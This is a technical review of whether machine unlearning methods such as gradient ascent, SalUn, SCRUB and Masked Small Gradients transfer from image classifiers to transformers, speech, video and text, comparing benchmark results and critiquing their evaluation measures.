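# Do Machine Unlearning Methods Transfer Between Images, Audio, Time Series and Language?

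## What unlearning is and what it means for a method to transfer

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a chosen part of its data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Developers also want to remove mislabelled, outdated or poisoned examples. Retraining without the unwanted data solves the problem exactly but can be expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training the language model GPT-4 once cost over $100 million. Most research therefore looks for cheaper methods.

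Researchers designed and compared most of the well-known unlearning methods on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. Researchers disagree about whether the same methods work on other modalities, or kinds of data, such as audio, time series and text.

An experiment in *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main terms. The original model is a network trained to sort 42,500 small photographs into 100 categories. The forget set is 4,250 of those photographs, picked at random, whose influence should be removed. The other 38,250 are the retain set. The retrained model is a second network, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The original model classified 98 per cent of the forget set correctly. The retrained model classified 55 per cent correctly, the same as its score on fresh test images, because it was not trained on the forget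 set. The difference of 43 points is the memorization gap, which an unlearning method should close without losing accuracy on the retain set.

The target accuracy on the forget set is therefore rarely zero. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that on an easier set of photographs with ten classes, the retrained model still classified about 95 per cent of the forget set correctly, because it had learned from thousands of similar pictures. This is typical of sample unlearning, which removes particular examples while their class stays in use. Class unlearning removes a whole class, so the retrained model has no examples of it to learn from. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that when only half of a class is removed, the retrained model still learns from the other half, and its predictions on new data are likely to stay close to the original model's.

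Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), unlearning succeeds if training on an example and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so the same data can yield many different models. Approximate methods don't guarantee this match, so researchers have to judge them by experiment.

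### The common objective

Most approximate methods continue training the original model with a new objective. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Speech Unlearning*, write it as

$$f' = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; L_f(D_f) + \lambda \, L_r(D_r)$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $L_f$ a forgetting loss, $L_r$ a retaining loss, and $\lambda$ a number that sets the balance between them. A loss is a measure of error that training pushes down. The methods differ in what they put into the two terms. "Task loss" below means the loss that trained the original model.

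| Method | Forgetting loss | Retaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Task loss with its sign reversed | None ($\lambda = 0$) |
| NegGrad+ | Task loss with its sign reversed | Task loss |
| Random labelling | Task loss on wrong labels | Task loss |
| SalUn | Task loss on wrong labels, changing only the most relevant weights | Task loss, changing the same weights |
| SCRUB | Distance from the original model's predictions, with its sign reversed | Distance from the original model's predictions, plus task loss |
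| Bad teaching | Distance from an untrained model's predictions | Distance from the original model's predictions |

Gradient ascent does nothing to protect what the model learned from the retain set, as *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) points out. NegGrad+ adds that protection. Random labelling goes back at least to *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020), where a few rounds of training on randomly chosen wrong labels were enough to obscure what the network had learned about the sensitive data.

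SalUn restricts random labelling to part of the network. For every weight, Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of the task loss on the forget set, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would change the loss. SalUn then updates only the weights whose gradient magnitude is above a threshold, usually the median, so half of the network stays frozen.

SCRUB comes from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. A frozen copy of the original model serves as "teacher" and the copy in training as "student". With $d(x;w)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output probabilities on an example (a measure that is zero when the two agree), the student's weights $w$ minimise

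$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x;w) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \ell(f(x;w),y) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} d(x;w)$$

where $\ell$ is the task loss, $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the two sets, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights to tune. Pursuing all of this at once made the loss oscillate. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore alternate, one pass over the forget set and one over the retain set, and finish with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage.

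Bad teaching also uses a teacher on the forget set, but an incompetent one, usually a network with random weights. The student's outputs are pushed towards this teacher's outputs, whereas in SCRUB they are only pushed away from the original model's.

The same method name can refer to different procedures. *RULER* (2026) tests a version of bad teaching that has no competent teacher and uses the true labels to protect performance on the retain set. Cheng and Amiri describe SCRUB as gradient ascent followed by a repair stage that compares internal representations, which differs from the alternating procedure above. Such differences may contribute to a poor score for "SCRUB" on a new kind of data.

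### Exact unlearning by sharding

Bourtoule and colleagues avoid approximation by preparing for deletion before training starts. Their scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), splits the training data into disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves its weights before adding each new slice. The system combines the models' predictions, most simply by majority vote. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the weights saved just before the example's slice was added and retrains only the affected model from there.

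With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the method was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from a pretrained network recovered most of the lost accuracy.

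SISA does not help with a model already in use that its developers trained in the ordinary way. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) warn in the survey *Machine Unlearning* that it may also work poorly on data that do not divide into independent shards. If one person's recordings are in all 20 shards, deleting those recordings means retraining all 20 models. A majority vote also requires labels to vote on, which a forecast of tomorrow's temperature does not have.

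### Membership inference attacks

Accuracy on the forget set is a coarse test. A membership inference attack can detect subtler signs that an example was in the training data. In the basic version that Kurmanji and colleagues describe, the evaluator records the unlearned model's loss on forget-set examples and on held-out test examples, then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups by loss alone. The method passes if the classifier does no better than chance, which is 50 per cent. On the hundred-category photographs, an attack of this type was 73 per cent accurate against the original model and 49 per cent accurate against the retrained one.

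An unusually high error on one photograph can reveal that somebody asked for its removal, and SCRUB is prone to this because it pushes the error up. Kurmanji and colleagues add a "rewind" step, which measures the final model's error on held-out examples distributed like the forget set, then returns to the saved checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to that figure. The attack also needs comparable examples, because if the forget set is all cats and the test set is not, the classifier can separate them without detecting any memory. More cat photographs are easy to find, but a particular week of share prices happens only once, so both the rewind and the attack are harder to transfer to time series.

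Hayes and colleagues call the basic version a population attack because it applies the same decision rule to every example. Their stronger alternative is a per-example attack. The best-known one for unlearning is U-LiRA (unlearning likelihood ratio attack), which Kurmanji and colleagues first adapted from privacy research. The evaluator trains many stand-in models on random parts of the data and runs the unlearning method on many forget sets. This gives two collections of confidence scores for each example, one from models that learned and then unlearned it and one from models that never saw it. The evaluator fits a normal curve to each collection and checks which curve makes the attacked model's score more likely. This takes a lot of computation. Kurmanji and colleagues trained 256 stand-in models and ran the unlearning method 10,000 times on each.

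Hayes and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on an image classifier and on Google's language model PaLM 2, where the attacks used the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the label to predict. On both models, population attacks, which take less computation, overstated the privacy that unlearning gave. Good results from a population attack alone are therefore weak evidence of privacy in any modality. For two leading methods, leakage also increased for over half of the training examples that nobody had asked to remove.

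### Why other kinds of data might be different

Two publications raised the question of other modalities. In 2023, Xu and colleagues observed that research had concentrated on collections of separate examples and on graphs, and named text, speech and multimedia as the next step, although their survey lists some text collections among the datasets in use. In 2024, Cadet and colleagues compared 18 methods on images only and listed time series, audio, speech and language as future work. They were cautious about extending their results because other data and models may rely on different inductive biases and because examples in audio and sequential data depend on one another, but they did not test either reason.

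An inductive bias is an assumption, built into a network or its training, that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels at a time (locality) and uses the same weights at every position (weight sharing), so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere in the image. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as image patches or text tokens, and each layer uses attention to mix information between them in proportions that depend on their content. Attention lets distant pieces interact directly, but the network must learn from data much of the locality that is built into a convolution.

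Most language models are transformers further restricted to predicting each token from the tokens before it. Every token of a document is therefore a training target, whereas a photograph in a classifier has a single label. Pretraining adds another bias, because many speech and language models start from weights trained earlier on a far larger collection. If retraining restarts from those weights, even the "retrained" model keeps whatever it learned about the forget set from that collection.

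Some unlearning methods depend directly on such features. One of the 18 in the image comparison swaps the rows and columns of the convolutional filters and then trains on the retain set, so it only works on networks with convolutional filters. SalUn depends on them less directly. Its assumption that the weights most relevant to the forget set can change without disrupting the rest may hold better for some networks than for others.

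As for dependence, two examples are independent if, once one knows the population they come from, seeing one is no help in predicting the other. Photographs picked at random come close. Three departures from independence recur in other modalities:

- **Same speaker.** Recordings of one person share a voice, so the retained recordings still carry much of what the deleted ones contained.
- **Overlapping time windows.** A forecasting model learns from windows, each a stretch of past values with the future values to predict, and neighbouring windows have many values in common.
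- **The same fact in many documents.** Deleting one page that gives a person's birthplace leaves every other page that gives it.

In all of these, the retain set contains some of the information in the forget set, so the retrained model will have that information too, and the memorization gap may be small. The two terms of the common objective also conflict, since the forgetting loss penalizes the same patterns that the retaining loss reinforces. A similar problem is already known in graphs, where Xu and colleagues report that methods designed for independent data often fail because removing a node means dealing with its influence on its neighbours.

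Arguments about speech tend to confuse dependence between examples with dependence inside one example. Cheng and Amiri suggest that unlearning may fail on speech because neighbouring moments of a recording are correlated. But neighbouring pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated too, so this property alone can hardly explain a difference between speech and images. A better candidate is dependence between recordings, since one voice can recur across hundreds of them.

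### Three meanings of transfer

Saying that a method transfers may mean only that it runs on the new data, which does not show that it makes a model forget. Gradient ascent needs only a loss, so it runs on almost any neural network. Other methods need small changes. Random labelling needs a definition of a wrong label, so for text generation, *MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) pairs the input with an output from a different, retained example. It also adapts bad teaching by comparing the two models' predictions token by token.

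Transfer may also mean that a method keeps its rank among its competitors. Ranks can change easily even when the data, network and task stay fixed. Fan and colleagues measured the gap between each method's results and those of the retrained model, averaged over four scores, on the ten-category photographs. When the forget set grew from 10 to 50 per cent of the training data, the gap for boundary shrink, which relabels each forgotten image with its nearest wrong class, rose from 2.67 points, one of the smaller gaps, to 8.13, the largest. If methods rank differently on speech, that is therefore weak evidence about speech unless the forget set was the same size. Rank also only compares methods with one another, so the highest-ranked method may still be useless.

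In the most demanding sense, a method transfers if it comes close to the retrained model on the new data. This sense matters for a deletion request, but not everyone accepts retraining as the standard. In *MU-Bench*, Cheng and Amiri object that retraining can be too costly or impossible, that an abstract concept may correspond to no identifiable set of examples, and that retrained models often keep a high accuracy on the forget set. They count low accuracy on that set as success. The practical objections are sound, but the one about accuracy is weaker, because a model that never saw the forget set can only get those examples right by generalising. On the ten-category photographs, a method that brought forget-set accuracy down to chance would score well by their measure but miss the retrained model's accuracy by about 85 points. Kurmanji and colleagues seek the highest possible error on the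 forget set when the aim is to remove a harmful bias, and the retrained model's error when the aim is privacy.

The cases that follow concern whether a method developed on photographs also works on a speech model or a forecasting model. A separate question is whether removing something from the text answers of a model that handles both text and images also removes it from the model's handling of images. Cheng and Amiri raise this question for speech. They note that the speech recogniser Whisper learns sound and language together, so unlearning a recording may require removing associated text.

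When a method fails on new data, the cause may be the kind of data, the network, the task or the measure of forgetting. Experiments often change several of these at once. Fan and colleagues applied standard methods from image classification to a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to try to stop it from drawing aeroplanes. Gradient ascent and random labelling ruined the model's pictures of other things, and further training on the retain set alone did not stop it from drawing aeroplanes. The data were still small photographs from the same ten-category collection, so the change of task and network was enough to make the methods fail within a single modality.

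## Image classification: eighteen methods on two kinds of network

In 2024, Cadet and colleagues tested 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers under the same conditions, so their results are a useful point of comparison for other modalities. Three of the methods are old baselines: gradient ascent, random labelling and fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set. Seven came from a public competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The other eight came from the research literature and include SCRUB, SalUn, NegGrad+ and bad teaching.

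The five datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in ten and a hundred categories, respectively) and UTKFace (faces sorted into five age groups). The two networks were ResNet18, a convolutional network, and TinyViT, a vision transformer with about 11 million weights. TinyViT was not run on UTKFace, which leaves nine pairings of dataset and network. The forget set was always a random tenth of the training data.

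Unlearning methods are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and earlier comparisons often used default values. Cadet and colleagues instead ran three searches of 100 trials for each method on each pairing. They then applied the best settings to ten original models trained from different random weights. The nine pairings alone required 50,220 unlearned models, and the whole study required over 100,000.

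### Measures and main results

The main accuracy measure is retention deviation,

$$\text{RetDev} = \sum_{S \in \{D_r,\, D_f,\, D_t\}} \left| \frac{a_u(S)}{a_R(S)} - 1 \right|$$

where $a_u(S)$ is the unlearned model's accuracy on a set $S$, $a_R(S)$ is the retrained model's, and $D_t$ is the test set. Zero is a perfect match. The original ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 scores 0.85, nearly all of it from the memorization gap.

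The privacy measure, indiscernibility, is $1 - |2m - 1|$, where $m$ is the accuracy of a population attack at separating the forget set from the test set. It equals 1 when the attack does no better than chance. A badly damaged model can also score 1 if it is equally bad on both sets.

For each measure and pairing, a clustering algorithm sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups. The table shows how often each of ten methods landed in the best group.

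| Method | Accuracy, ResNet18 (of 5) | Accuracy, TinyViT (of 4) | Privacy, ResNet18 (of 5) | Privacy, TinyViT (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Convolution Transpose | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (competition winner) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| SalUn | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Random labelling | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| NegGrad+ | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
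| SCRUB | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bad teaching | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cadet and colleagues name Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose as the most reliable methods. On ResNet18, these methods ran on average 5.3 and 10.6 times faster than retraining, respectively. Fine-tuning did surprisingly well for a method that never uses the forget set. Gradient ascent did so badly that Cadet and colleagues recommend NegGrad+ as the baseline instead. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, failed to produce ten usable models on any pairing.

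The counts favour consistent methods and don't show how large the differences are. On MNIST the original ResNet18 has a deviation of only 0.01, so there is almost nothing to forget, yet MNIST counts as much as CIFAR-100. Masked Small Gradients was never on the Pareto frontier, meaning that on every pairing some other method matched or beat it on both measures. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18 its deviation was 0.71, and only gradient ascent did worse. Its accuracy was 38 per cent on both the forget set and the test set, 17 points below the retrained model on each, yet its indiscernibility was 1.00.

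Cadet and colleagues also tested the best-performing methods against U-LiRA, the stronger per-example attack, using 640 unlearned models per method. They report that Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose withstood it. This test covered only ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the memorization gap is about 9 points, compared with 43 on CIFAR-100. It is still unknown whether either method withstands the attack on a transformer or on a dataset with a larger memorization gap.

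Even the population attack's results need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-100, it flagged 10 per cent of the forget set as forgotten data in all ten retrained ResNet18 models, which had never seen those images. The attack evidently flags some images for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

### Masked Small Gradients

This method took second place in the competition. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the organisers' report, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

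1. Compute the gradient of the NegGrad+ loss, over the forget and retain sets, for every convolutional weight.
2. Select the 30 per cent of these weights whose gradients are smallest in absolute value.
3. Reset the selected weights to fresh starting values.
4. Train on the retain set, with full-size gradients for the reset weights and gradients cut to a tenth for the other convolutional weights.

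It may seem odd to reset the weights with the smallest gradients. If $L$ is the task loss and $c$ a positive constant, the gradient for a weight $\theta_j$ is proportional to

$$g_j = \frac{\partial L(D_r)}{\partial \theta_j} - c\,\frac{\partial L(D_f)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

This is small if neither set has much influence on the weight, or if both sets pull it the same way and the terms cancel. Cadet and colleagues say the method finds the weights that contribute most to the forgotten information, but that doesn't fit such a rule well. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), who are at Kookmin University like the second-placed team, give a better explanation in *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*. Their newer method resets weights whose gradients on the forget set and the training data are similar. They argue that these weights encode shared features,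 which would otherwise help the network retain the forget set during later training.

The only part of the method specific to convolutional networks is its restriction to convolutional weights. Every weight has a gradient, so the same rule could select from the attention and feed-forward matrices in a plain transformer. It is unclear how much damage the reset would do there. In ResNet18, 30 per cent of the filters can be retrained on tens of thousands of photographs, but a language model might lose knowledge from pretraining that a small retain set cannot restore.

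### Convolution Transpose

Convolution Transpose swaps the rows and columns of each convolutional filter, then trains the network on the retain set. In a three-by-three filter, the top right weight swaps with the bottom left one, so a vertical edge detector becomes a horizontal edge detector.

The swap has an exact meaning in a network like ResNet18. For a filter $w$ and an image $x$, with $*$ for convolution and $\top$ for the swap of rows and columns,

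$$w^{\top} * x = (w * x^{\top})^{\top}$$

If every filter is transposed, the same identity holds at every layer, and ResNet18 ends by averaging over all positions, which removes the outer transposition. The altered network therefore responds to a photograph exactly as the original responded to that photograph flipped along its diagonal. Transposing the filters erases nothing by itself, since flipping a forgotten photograph would recover the original answer. The forgetting has to happen in the second step, when the network learns to classify unflipped photographs again from the retain set only. It recovers quickly, perhaps because it starts with well-formed filters.

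This is the clearest case of an unlearning method that relies on an inductive bias. The identity depends on small filters that apply the same weights at every position, and the flip is useful because photographs have two spatial axes and a usual way up. A plain vision transformer converts each square image patch with one shared matrix, so a developer could do nearly the same thing by transposing the patch weights and rearranging the position codes to match. A filter over a sound wave or a series of prices has only one axis, but it could be reversed, which amounts to playing the data backwards. Text tokens have no such geometry, and transposing an attention matrix would scramble its numbers. Cadet and colleagues tested none of these substitutes.

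Both methods still did well on TinyViT. Cadet and colleagues explain that the part of this transformer that encodes positions contains two-dimensional convolutions, which the methods can act on. Their results therefore show transfer to a transformer with some convolutions, but they don't test the methods on networks without any.

The benchmark version of Convolution Transpose is also simpler than the competition entry it came from, which finished fifth. Each entry had to produce 512 unlearned models. One of the two team members, toshi_k (2024), explains in *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* that about half of the team's models came from altering the supplied model and training it on the retain set, and the rest from a separate approach that gave new labels to part of the forget set. The competition's organisers could not reproduce the entry and left it out of their analysis.

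### The competition winner on other data

The competition drew 1,121 teams. They had to take a ResNet18 trained to estimate age from photographs of faces and make it forget some of the people in its training data, who accounted for about 2 per cent of the images. For every forgotten image, the organisers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. They lowered the score of any method that lost accuracy on other images.

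The winning method, which Cadet and colleagues call Forget-Contrast-Strengthen, does not require convolutions. It starts with one pass that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every class. Each of the eight rounds that follow drives the outputs for forgotten and retained images apart, then trains on the retain set.

Triantafillou and colleagues then tried the leading methods on handwritten digits and letters, with the same network and a dataset of the same size. They tuned the methods only lightly, trying three values for each of three settings, and found none that worked well for the winner. Random labelling, a much older method, beat some of the top entries, though the team cautions that more tuning might change the ranking.

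Cadet and colleagues tuned far more heavily and still found the winner less reliable across datasets and networks. Their retention deviations show how much the order of methods can change (lower is better):

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | CIFAR-100, TinyViT | UTKFace, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Random labelling | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
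| Convolution Transpose | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| SalUn | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Bad teaching | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The competition's winner had the lowest deviation on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18. On UTKFace it came twelfth of the 17 methods that produced usable models, even though UTKFace is closer to the competition, where the task was also to estimate age from faces with a ResNet18. However, the competition's forget set contained all the photographs of selected people, whereas Cadet and colleagues chose photographs at random. Changing only the network also had a large effect. Masked Small Gradients ranked near the bottom on ResNet18 but in the middle on TinyViT.

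The methods' ranks are thus unstable even within images, as they are among forecasting networks trained on the same share prices. If SCRUB ranked third on photographs and ninth on speech, that alone would not show that modality matters, because its rank could change as much on a different set of photographs. Stronger evidence would be a change larger than the usual variation among image datasets, or a failure with a known mechanism, such as when a method needs to swap a filter's two axes but the filter has only one.

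### Transformers without convolutions

A more recent study, *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026), includes three kinds of transformer, which differ more from ResNet18. In ViT, every image patch can attend to every other. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges patches in deeper layers, which restores some of the locality of a convolutional network. DINOv2 resembles ViT but was trained on unlabelled images. The study did not test Masked Small Gradients or Convolution Transpose, the two leaders of the 2024 benchmark, so it does not show how well they would work on these networks.

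The forget set was 3,000 images, in equal parts with low, medium and high estimated memorization, and the methods unlearned one part after another. The main score multiplies three terms,

$$(1 - \Delta_f)(1 - \Delta_r)(1 - \Delta_t)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain or test set. A privacy version replaces $\Delta_f$ with the difference in the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack classifies as unseen. In both, 1 is a perfect match. On CIFAR-100, with one of the two ways of estimating memorization, the results were as follows (accuracy score / privacy score):

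| Network | Fine-tuning | NegGrad+ | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| ViT-Small | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| DINOv2-Small | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.84 |

NegGrad+ has the best accuracy score on all four networks, so Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that rankings from convolutional networks do not carry over to transformers is too strong for these figures. It fits CIFAR-10 better, where fine-tuning led on ResNet-18, SalUn on ViT-Small and NegGrad+ on Swin-Tiny. In absolute terms, methods designed on convolutional networks transferred well, often scoring at least as high on transformers. LetheViT, designed specifically for vision transformers, had lower accuracy scores than fine-tuning on all three transformers.

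They also conclude that ViT favours fine-tuning and Swin favours methods based on gradient ascent. They suggest that ViT's global attention spreads what the network learns over more of its weights than Swin's attention in small windows does. SalUn's best threshold did differ, at 0.1 for ViT and 0.3 for Swin. But on CIFAR-100 with ViT, fine-tuning ranks first only on the privacy score, and it ranks last of the three methods on accuracy.

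Changing only the size of the network can also change how the methods rank. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-Small, SalUn had the highest accuracy score (0.96) and NegGrad+ the lowest (0.92). With ViT-Tiny, a smaller version of the same design, NegGrad+ had the highest (0.96) and SalUn the lowest (0.85).

Pretraining complicates the comparison further. All the transformers, including the retrained ones, started from weights trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the retrained transformers classified 86 to 94 per cent of the forget set correctly, against 50 to 63 per cent for the retrained ResNet-18. The transformers therefore had little to unlearn, and with one choice of forget set the untouched ViT-Small scored 0.94, slightly above the fine-tuned one. The same problem affects comparisons between a convolutional image classifier and a pretrained speech or language model, since part of an apparent effect of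 the data or the network may come from pretraining.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of network. With the other way of estimating memorization, SalUn had the best accuracy score on CIFAR-100 with ViT-Small (0.92) and the worst privacy score (0.60). Its accuracy on the forget set was 65 per cent, close to the retrained model's 69 per cent. But the attack classified 81 per cent of the forget set as unseen, far too many compared with 43 per cent for the retrained model.

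Lee and colleagues argue that such mismatches are common because most methods act on one property of the output. Random labels, for instance, lower the probability of the correct class but do not make the predictions as uncertain as they would be on unseen data. They suspect that methods overfit to the property their designers used to evaluate them, which was loss for SCRUB with its rewind step and confidence in the correct class for SalUn.

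## One test of the same methods on images, text, speech and video

The benchmarks described so far used only images. Cheng and Amiri presented a broader one, *MU-Bench*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. They ran five methods (gradient ascent, random labelling, bad teaching, SCRUB and SalUn) on nine datasets, which include text, speech and video as well as photographs.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Original models |
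|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Sort photographs into 100 classes | 50,000 | ResNet, MobileNet V2, ConvNeXt, ViT, Swin |
| IMDB | Label film reviews positive or negative | 25,000 | BERT, DistilBERT, Electra |
| DDI-2013 | Identify drug interactions in biomedical text | 25,000 | BioBERT, PubMedBERT |
| NLVR2 | Judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 62,000 | ViLT |
| Speech Commands | Recognise a spoken keyword | 85,000 | HuBERT, Wav2Vec 2.0, Whisper |
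| UCF101 | Recognise the action in a video clip | 9,300 | VideoMAE |
| SAMSum | Summarise a chat | 14,000 | T5 |
| BioFact | Write a celebrity's biography | 183 | Alpaca, Vicuna |
| Tiny ImageNet | Draw a picture from a text prompt | 20,000 | Stable Diffusion |

Cheng and Amiri drew each forget set at random from the training data, varying its size from 1 to 10 per cent in one-point steps. This is 850 to 8,500 recordings on Speech Commands, but only about 2 to 18 people on BioFact. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They tried only four learning rates, compared with Cadet and colleagues' 300 tuning trials, so some methods that failed might have worked with better settings.

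Cheng and Amiri did not allow unlearning to take longer than retraining, since a slower method would have no practical use. This limit most disadvantages bad teaching, which processes the forget and retain sets together and so needs more computation per step. With a fixed amount of computation, random labelling and SalUn outperformed bad teaching. It is unclear what the limit means for Alpaca, Vicuna and Stable Diffusion, which Cheng and Amiri used as released, because true retraining would mean repeating the pretraining.

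A method does well if its model stays accurate on the test and retain sets, becomes inaccurate on the forget set and resists a membership inference attack. The evaluation does not use retrained models.

### Results by dataset

Gradient ascent usually lowered accuracy on the forget set in the classification tasks, but it also badly damaged accuracy on everything else. For the other four methods, Cheng and Amiri describe the results as follows:

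| Dataset | Random labelling and SalUn | Bad teaching | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Keep test accuracy but fail to forget | Near chance on the forget set, 40% on the test and retain sets | Similar accuracy on all three sets |
| IMDB | Forget, with little loss | Fails to forget | Fails to forget |
| DDI-2013 | Forget | Fails to forget | Forgets, with some loss on the test set |
| NLVR2 | Forget | Fails to forget | Fails to forget |
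| Speech Commands | Remove very little | Heavy loss on the test set | Heavy loss on the test set |
| UCF101 | Fail to forget | Fails to forget | Fails to forget |
| SAMSum and BioFact | Little effect on any set | Damages all sets | Damages all sets |

They name random labelling and SalUn as the most effective methods overall, but they report that these two succeeded on only three of the six classification datasets. All three datasets have text in the input.

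They also conclude that audio and video classification are especially hard for existing methods. On Speech Commands, every method either removed very little or did too much damage. But the results on CIFAR-100 were similar: random labelling and SalUn did not forget, and bad teaching forgot but greatly reduced test accuracy. Speech was not the worst on average forget-set performance either. The average, where lower counts as better, was 42.8 on Speech Commands, 55.5 on CIFAR-100 and 76.6 on UCF101. The low figure for speech may simply reflect the damage done by bad teaching and SCRUB.

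Cheng and Amiri report that accuracy on the video forget set stayed above 90 per cent for all the methods, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 76.6. In any case, high accuracy need not mean that the model remembers the deleted clips. UCF101 includes several clips from each longer video, so random deletion usually leaves some clips from the same video in the retain set. A model retrained without the deleted clips could probably still classify them easily.

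Cheng and Amiri suggest that the methods failed because they cannot handle correlations between audio waves or between video frames, but they did not test this explanation. A side experiment with SuperLoss, a technique that gives less weight to examples with a large loss, often the hard ones, suggests that the speech result depends partly on the training procedure. Average performance on the forget set fell from 42.8 to 17.4 on Speech Commands but hardly changed on most other datasets. They do not give test accuracy alongside these averages, so the drop could reflect damage to the model instead of forgetting. Their 2025 study of speech also uses the Speech Commands recordings.

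The success on NLVR2 is also doubtful. The task has only two answers, true and false, so a "wrong label" is always the opposite answer. SalUn brought accuracy on the forget set close to zero, which Cheng and Amiri say may be low enough to leak information. If a model is almost always wrong on a two-answer task, anyone can recover the correct answers by reversing its output.

The privacy results do not help to decide between the methods, because the appendix lists the same five numbers, from 8.6 for gradient ascent to 14.7 for bad teaching, both as the attack's success rate in per cent and as unlearning time in hours. At least one of the tables must contain a copying error.

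### Adapting the methods to generation

In the generation tasks, random labelling uses a retained example's output as the wrong label for a deleted example. If the deleted example is a chat about a birthday party, the model might be trained to respond with the summary of a retained chat about a train delay.

In classification, a wrong label competes directly with the right one, since raising the probability of "cat" lowers that of "dog". In generation, random labelling replaces the right summary with a fluent one that would be correct for another input. Many of its words would also fit the right summary, so much of the training doesn't make the deleted content less likely. The model may also learn to rely less on its input. Either effect could help explain why random labelling and SalUn changed little on any set in SAMSum and BioFact.

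Bad teaching has a different problem. It trains the model to copy, word by word, an untrained language model that spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. This penalises ordinary grammar as well as the deleted facts, and the retained examples need the same grammar, which may be why bad teaching damaged performance on all sets. Cheng and Amiri conclude that comparing output probabilities is largely restricted to classification, while methods that use the task loss or internal representations can work for both classification and generation.

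SAMSum and BioFact also use a different measure of success, the ROUGE-L score, which reflects how much of the reference text's wording appears in the same order in the output. Unlike accuracy, ROUGE-L has no obvious chance level, and two unrelated summaries will usually share some words, so it is harder to say what score a model should have after forgetting.

The methods had more effect on text-to-image generation. All five made pictures match the deleted prompts less closely, with limited harm to other prompts. Cheng and Amiri also used an image classifier to check whether the pictures still showed the deleted class. It recognised that class in 48.2 per cent of pictures after SalUn, 64.6 after random labelling, 69.1 after bad teaching and 75.8 after SCRUB. They report that SalUn beat the other methods by 5.1 points on average, but that average includes gradient ascent, which scored far lower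 than SalUn, at 3.7 per cent. A low score can also mean that the pictures are ruined, as happened when Fan and colleagues used gradient ascent on a diffusion model.

### Should the retrained model be the standard?

Cheng and Amiri call the retrained model an inappropriate standard, first because similarity to it can mislead. An unlearned model's weights may differ from the retrained model's even though it has forgotten just as well, while two models trained on entirely different data can end up with matching weights. This is a good argument against comparing weights, but most evaluations compare outputs. Evaluators also don't have to rely on a single retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses a population of them to measure how much retrained models differ from one another, and checks whether the unlearned model's internal representations fall within that range. Methods with good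 output scores often remained far outside it.

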